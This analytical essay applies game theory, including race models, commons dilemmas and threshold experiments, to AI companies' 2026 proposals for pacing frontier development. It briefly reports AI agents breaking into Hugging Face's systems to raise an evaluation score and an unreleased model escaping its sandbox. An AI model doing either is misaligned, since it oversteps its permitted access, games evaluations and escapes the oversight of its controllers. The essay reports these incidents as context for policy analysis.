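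Accepting a default was often sensible in this task, because the default was usually a decent basket. People earned an average of 175 points with a default and 161 without one. Suggestions are a better test of blind compliance, since the game picked the suggested basket at random. People accepted 35% of suggestions made before they had made a choice and 25% of those made afterwards. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning accepted 64% of the early suggestions and only 13% of the late ones, although the timing was unrelated to the basket's value. With more reasoning, this gap shrank to about the human level.

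These choices each involved only one player, so a model that reasoned more had no incentive to exploit anyone. In a common-pool game, more reasoning could help a model reject a bad default, but it could also lead the model to exploit players who accept a good one.

Cherep and colleagues also estimate that, in the task with defaults, GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much with low reasoning effort as with minimal effort, and more than 100 times as much with medium effort. Operators who need thousands of small decisions a day therefore have good reason to choose minimal effort, the setting at which GPT-5 accepted 99% of defaults.

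## What the games can say about AI developers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity evaluation. Soon afterwards, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the leading AI companies' position in terms of game theory. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, OpenAI's chief scientist and senior researchers at Meta and Google DeepMind had signed a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary.

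No experiment has studied AI companies deciding how fast to build. Applying the games to them is an argument by analogy, and it depends on what resource the companies are assumed to share.

### What the shared resource would be

For AI developers, the shared resource could plausibly be a margin of safety, meaning the amount of risky development the world can absorb before something goes badly wrong. It could also be the public's trust in AI or the time left to prepare for more powerful systems.

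| Candidate | Does one firm's use leave less for others? | Is it hard to keep firms out? | Does one firm's restraint raise another's gain from going ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin of safety | Only if danger depends on the total | Yes | Usually |
| Public trust | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Time to prepare | No, the fastest firm sets it for everyone | Yes | Usually |

The margin of safety resembles a fishery if danger grows with the total amount of risky activity, for instance because every poorly secured model adds to the number of cyberattacks. If three of four equally active companies cut their risky activity by half, the total falls by 37.5%. But if the danger depends only on the most dangerous system, and the fourth company has it, their cuts don't reduce it. A company well behind the leader then uses up none of the margin, so the margin isn't a common-pool resource and the formulas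 for the investment game don't apply.

Trust is closer to a real commons. An accident at one company can turn people against all of them, and a careless company benefits from the reputation careful ones have earned. But companies can also keep some trust for themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that rivals took more interest in the practice after recruits told them it was why they had joined Anthropic.

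Time to prepare is more like a public good than a common-pool resource. It isn't rivalrous, because every company and government uses the same months at once, and the slowest companies can't provide it alone.

The last column matters most for the effect of wording. When a company holds back, its customers and researchers may move to rivals, which makes going ahead more profitable for those rivals. The investment game has the same feature, which can make a prosocial label backfire. But a company that hurries mainly because it fears being overtaken has less reason to hurry when the others slow down.

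### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models that fear directly. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other.

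Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses s, the other team can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, which is then roughly its chance of a safe victory. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. It prefers to lose as long as

s ≤ Δ/e

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead (Δ) of 0.3 and e at 0.5, the safety level is 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. If the teams consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, e is 1 and the chance rises to 70%.

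More teams make matters worse because the top two are then usually closer together. The table's figures are for an e of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Teams | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability, even its own | Average chance if every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |

The second surprise in the table is that the race is more dangerous when teams know their positions. If a team doesn't know how far ahead it is, it has some reason to take precautions in case it wins. Teams that do know cut precautions until the leader is only just safe from being overtaken.

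These percentages follow from harsh assumptions and aren't forecasts. The assumptions are that there is exactly one winner, that the teams can't make agreements, and that precautions only slow them down. The last assumption is wrong if customers prefer safe products.

The race also reverses an incentive in the investment game, where players do best to invest more when they expect others to invest less (strategic substitutes). In the race, if the trailing team becomes more careful, the leader can add the same amount of caution and still win. A team that expects restraint from its rival therefore gives up less by showing restraint itself, although the trailing team will still take more risk to overtake a leader who is too careful.

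### Three readings of the same rivalry

LaCroix and Mohseni, in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, treat following ethical guidelines as a social dilemma. In their model, actors copy whatever has worked, with some randomness. Cooperation does best in small groups, when it requires little sacrifice and the actors think failure is likely to be disastrous. The lesson is about cooperation in general because, despite the title, the resource in this model isn't something that companies deplete by extracting units.

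*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) relies less on a single game. Askell and her colleagues argue that competition could lead companies to spend too little on safety, and list five conditions that favour cooperation: trust, a shared gain from cooperating, little harm from cooperating with a defector, little to gain from defecting, and a shared loss if everyone defects. Changing these conditions can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem, where each company would cooperate if it were confident that the others would too.

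*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) makes a similar distinction for AI systems between miscoordination, in which the parties want the same thing but fail to get it, and conflict, in which their goals differ. A third danger is collusion, which is cooperation that harms outsiders. Collusion matters for companies too, because an agreement to slow down could also protect the leaders from competitors.

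Telling the readings apart requires knowing what a company would do if it were certain that every rival would stop. A comment by RogerDearnaley on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) gives some useful numbers. Suppose a company thinks there is about an 80% chance that things go well if it builds powerful AI quickly, and a 60% chance if someone else does. Stopping alone then lowers that chance by 20 percentage points. If everyone slowing down would raise the chance to, say, 90%, a company that cares only about the outcome faces a coordination problem, and should slow down whenever it trusts the others to do so. The problem becomes a prisoner's dilemma if being first is worth more to the company than the 10 points of safety it would give up.

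This reasoning can also lead careful people to race. At most one company can be the most responsible, but every company can believe that it is and conclude that stopping alone would make the world less safe.

The coordination game seems to best describe what the companies' leaders say, and the prisoner's dilemma may better describe their commercial incentives. The commons is the weakest of the three as a model of the race itself, but it fits public trust and the accumulation of smaller harms better.

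### When nobody knows where the danger starts

The laboratory game closest to this situation is the threshold game, which comes from research on climate change. Players lose most of their money unless the group contributes enough to avoid a catastrophe. It was the most common design among the climate games that Martin and colleagues reviewed, used in 67 studies.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), players in groups of ten could each contribute up to 20 chips. A player's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the other ten cost €1 each. Each player received €0.05 for every chip the group contributed. Before choosing, players could propose a group target and pledge an amount, but neither was binding.

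In one version, everyone lost €15 unless the group contributed at least 150 chips. If everyone else gives 15 chips, a player who gives nothing instead of 15 saves €5.25 but loses €15, so nobody gains by cheating and players need only trust one another. In another version, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, with equal probability. Beyond 100, each extra chip lowers the chance of the €15 loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player, or €0.20 with the ordinary return. The chip costs its giver €1 and brings the group as a whole €2, so uncertainty about the threshold turns the coordination problem back into a prisoner's dilemma.

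The players behaved much as this predicts. Groups usually avoided the catastrophe when they knew the threshold, but cooperation collapsed when they didn't, even though players still talked about collective targets. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. This suggests that disagreement over how bad an AI disaster would be may harm cooperation less than disagreement over how much capability would cause it.

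In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range of uncertainty about the tipping point step by step. Groups often succeeded when the range was narrow and almost always failed when it was wide, with a sharp change in behaviour at a dividing line between the two. Better science therefore helps cooperation only if it narrows the range past that line.

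A formula that Mantilla gives for the request game indicates how much might be enough. Suppose n players share a pool that holds at least α units and at most β. Selfish players can keep to equal shares of the safe amount α only if

β ≤ α(n + 1)/n

At the safe total, a player who takes one more unit gains 1 but has a 1/(β − α) chance of losing their share, α/n. Stopping there is therefore in the player's interest only if the highest possible limit, β, is no more than 25% above the lowest, α, with four players, or 10% with ten. Nobody can locate the danger point in AI development nearly that precisely. By this reasoning, an agreement to stop "before it gets dangerous" is much weaker than an agreement to stop at a specific number, even if the number is somewhat arbitrary.

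One weakness of the analogy is that AI may not have a single threshold. Martin and colleagues object to modelling climate change with a single threshold, because damage varies over time and from place to place. Some harms from AI also grow gradually, and companies could learn from the early ones, whereas the players in Barrett and Dannenberg's game got no warning.

### The pacing proposals

By the end of 2026, the companies had begun to propose specific limits. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

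The same month, Amodei (2026) proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

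Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) followed in November. It outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way of pacing the most advanced models. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one, while Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days.

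The legal wait is four to six times as long as the voluntary one. The voting experiments give one reason to expect such a gap, since people who will hold back if others do can vote for more restraint than they would risk alone. Another possible reason is that a company might start with a short trial. Either way, the voluntary wait is a poor guide to how long Anthropic would agree to wait if its rivals had to wait as long.

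On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. Downes (2026) quotes its two principles: "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and proof of sufficient safeguards before each step up. Downes considers this "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is too harsh if someone independent decides when the safeguards are sufficient. If each company decides for itself, the objection is hard to answer, because a limit that moves whenever a company declares itself ready won't restrain anyone.

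OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes perplexity, or pretraining loss, as the yardstick. It measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, so lower is better. Pachocki suggests that companies commit not to pass a given level until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A number like this could give all AI companies the same point to stop at, as a known threshold did for Barrett and Dannenberg's players. The climate games offer some support for this, since Martin and colleagues cite an experiment by Gallier and colleagues in which ambitious but non-binding default contributions helped groups reach their target.

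Anthropic's chief science officer replied within days. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea and publishes Anthropic's own figures, but finds three drawbacks in loss as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises them:

- Loss misses what models learn in the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which they practise tasks and receive rewards. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 and a lower score too, 137 against 149, so the limit would have stopped the weaker model first.
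- A company could change its training in ways that make the loss look worse without making the model weaker.
- A limit on the first stage would push companies to do more of the second, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intended.

The third objection matches a laboratory result. When experimenters penalised players for overusing the pool, the players stole more from one another instead. Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. This closes some loopholes, but several measures are harder to agree on than one, and they give companies more to argue about.

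### Who checks, who pays and what a cheat gains

| Proposal | Who can see whether a company complies | Who pays | What one defector gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary six-week delay | Its staff and any embedded evaluators | The company that waits | Six weeks of training |
| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | Evaluators with access to internal work | Every company covered, and the state | Two to three months of AI-assisted research |
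| Shared limit on loss | Anyone able to check the company's figures | Each company that stops at the limit | A stronger model at little cost, if it can raise the loss on paper |

Amodei calls the embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing, and compares them with the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Without them, outsiders can tell little about whether a developer is keeping such a commitment. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and planned to spend the time on later stages of training anyway. A delay in pretraining, like a limit on pretraining loss, still allows reinforcement learning to continue.

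Another reader doubted that Anthropic would fake a pause unless superintelligence was only a few months away, because it would lose the public's trust for a very minor gain. That exception is the last-round problem again, since a company that expects to win permanently has no later rounds to worry about. Voluntary pacing is therefore likely to be weakest when superintelligence is close, which is also when it matters most.

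A six-week delay matters because, according to Amodei, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It would use up half of a 12-week lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a company's lead determines how much it can do for safety without being overtaken.

The same model raises the question of whether companies should share measurements. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that publishing OpenAI's perplexity figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. In a race without agreements, this knowledge makes everyone less careful. But companies can't agree on a limit that nobody measures. They could reduce the problem by letting an evaluator see the exact figures and announce only whether each company is below the limit.

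Enforcing an agreement between companies has the same problem as peer punishment, because a company that stopped sharing research with a rival that broke the agreement would also hurt itself. A law shifts that burden to the state and to every company it covers. Companies may also need the state's permission to coordinate, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Amodei says some forms of coordination are legally challenging for companies without government support.

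### Where the analogy breaks down

The players in most of the experiments had equal resources and payoffs. AI companies are few, which should help them cooperate, but they differ greatly in what they would lose by slowing down. The leader would give up its advantage, while a company six months behind may gain from any limit that binds only the leader. Laboratory players with unequal costs also found it harder to agree on limits.

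States are also players, and an agreement between American companies doesn't bind Chinese ones. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months at most and considers stopping AI development both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build it first. In the intergenerational voting game, a vote that bound only three of the five players failed to protect the resource. The AI case is less hopeless than that game because a group with a large enough lead could slow down somewhat without being overtaken, whereas no player in the game could get ahead of the others.

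Players in the laboratory can also learn from failure. Groups that overextracted in early rounds often improved, and experimenters could restart the game for the next group. If an AI company causes a catastrophe, nobody can start over. Companies can still learn from smaller incidents, and Amodei urges every company to act as if the attack on Hugging Face had been its own.

A company is also made up of people who may disagree. Its investors may want speed while its staff want caution, and people move between companies and talk to their friends at others. This could help companies cooperate. Martin and colleagues cite evidence that people greatly underestimate how much others support action on climate change. If AI researchers make the same mistake about their rivals, a statement signed by staff at several companies would correct it and give conditional cooperators a reason to hold back. *Pacing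 consensus* (Sloan 2026) quotes Pachocki as hoping that voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace until companies have shared safety standards. But signing a statement is easy, and a company's directors can ignore what its researchers signed.

Finally, in most of these games, a smaller catch is a loss only to the fishers. Slower AI development also delays benefits to people outside the companies, such as new medicines. Altman and Brockman add that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. An outsider can't work out the social optimum from the companies' payoffs alone, and the companies could agree on a pace that suits only them.

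### Does calling it a race make it one?

The label "race" implies that AI development has a finish line, one winner and a penalty for slowing down, all of which are disputable. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that talk of a race could encourage companies and governments to cut corners on safety, even if no race was under way.

Amodei has tried to give the word "race" a positive meaning. His "Race to the Top" means showing that responsible practices are possible and letting competition for staff and customers spread them. He stresses that it doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but concedes that it works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's rivals still end up running two races, one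 towards better practices and one towards superintelligence.

No published experiment appears to have changed only the word "race" in a game about AI development. The nearest thing to a behavioural test is Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise in which people act as the leaders of companies and states. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions and reports that races were destabilising and that cooperation between states was crucial to avoiding disaster. These findings are the facilitators' observations, and there was no control group. Players in a game about an AI race may race because they think they are supposed to.

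Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau (2017) tested the word "race" in another setting, in *Metaphors for the War (or Race) against Climate Change*. Americans who read about a "war" against climate change saw more urgency and said they were more willing to save energy than those who read about a "race". But in the article they read, everyone was racing against a common problem, and the researchers measured only what people said they would do, so the results don't show how a company responds to the idea that it is racing against another company.

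The experiments on names give a better basis for guessing how the word "race" affects AI developers. Names like "Wall Street" usually lowered cooperation in two-player games, probably because players expected less cooperation from each other. Calling AI development a "race" could do the same. But those players were mostly strangers who knew little except the payoffs and the name, while executives have years of information about their rivals and billions of dollars at stake. The word may have more influence on legislators and the public, who know less about the companies and help decide whether a binding limit is politically possible.

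Experimenters could run a direct, inexpensive test by calling Barrett and Dannenberg's game "the AI race" for some groups and "the AI safety project" for others, with a known threshold in half the groups and an uncertain one in the rest. If names work by changing expectations, the difference in behavior between the two names should be larger with a known threshold, because a player who trusts the others then has no reason to cheat.
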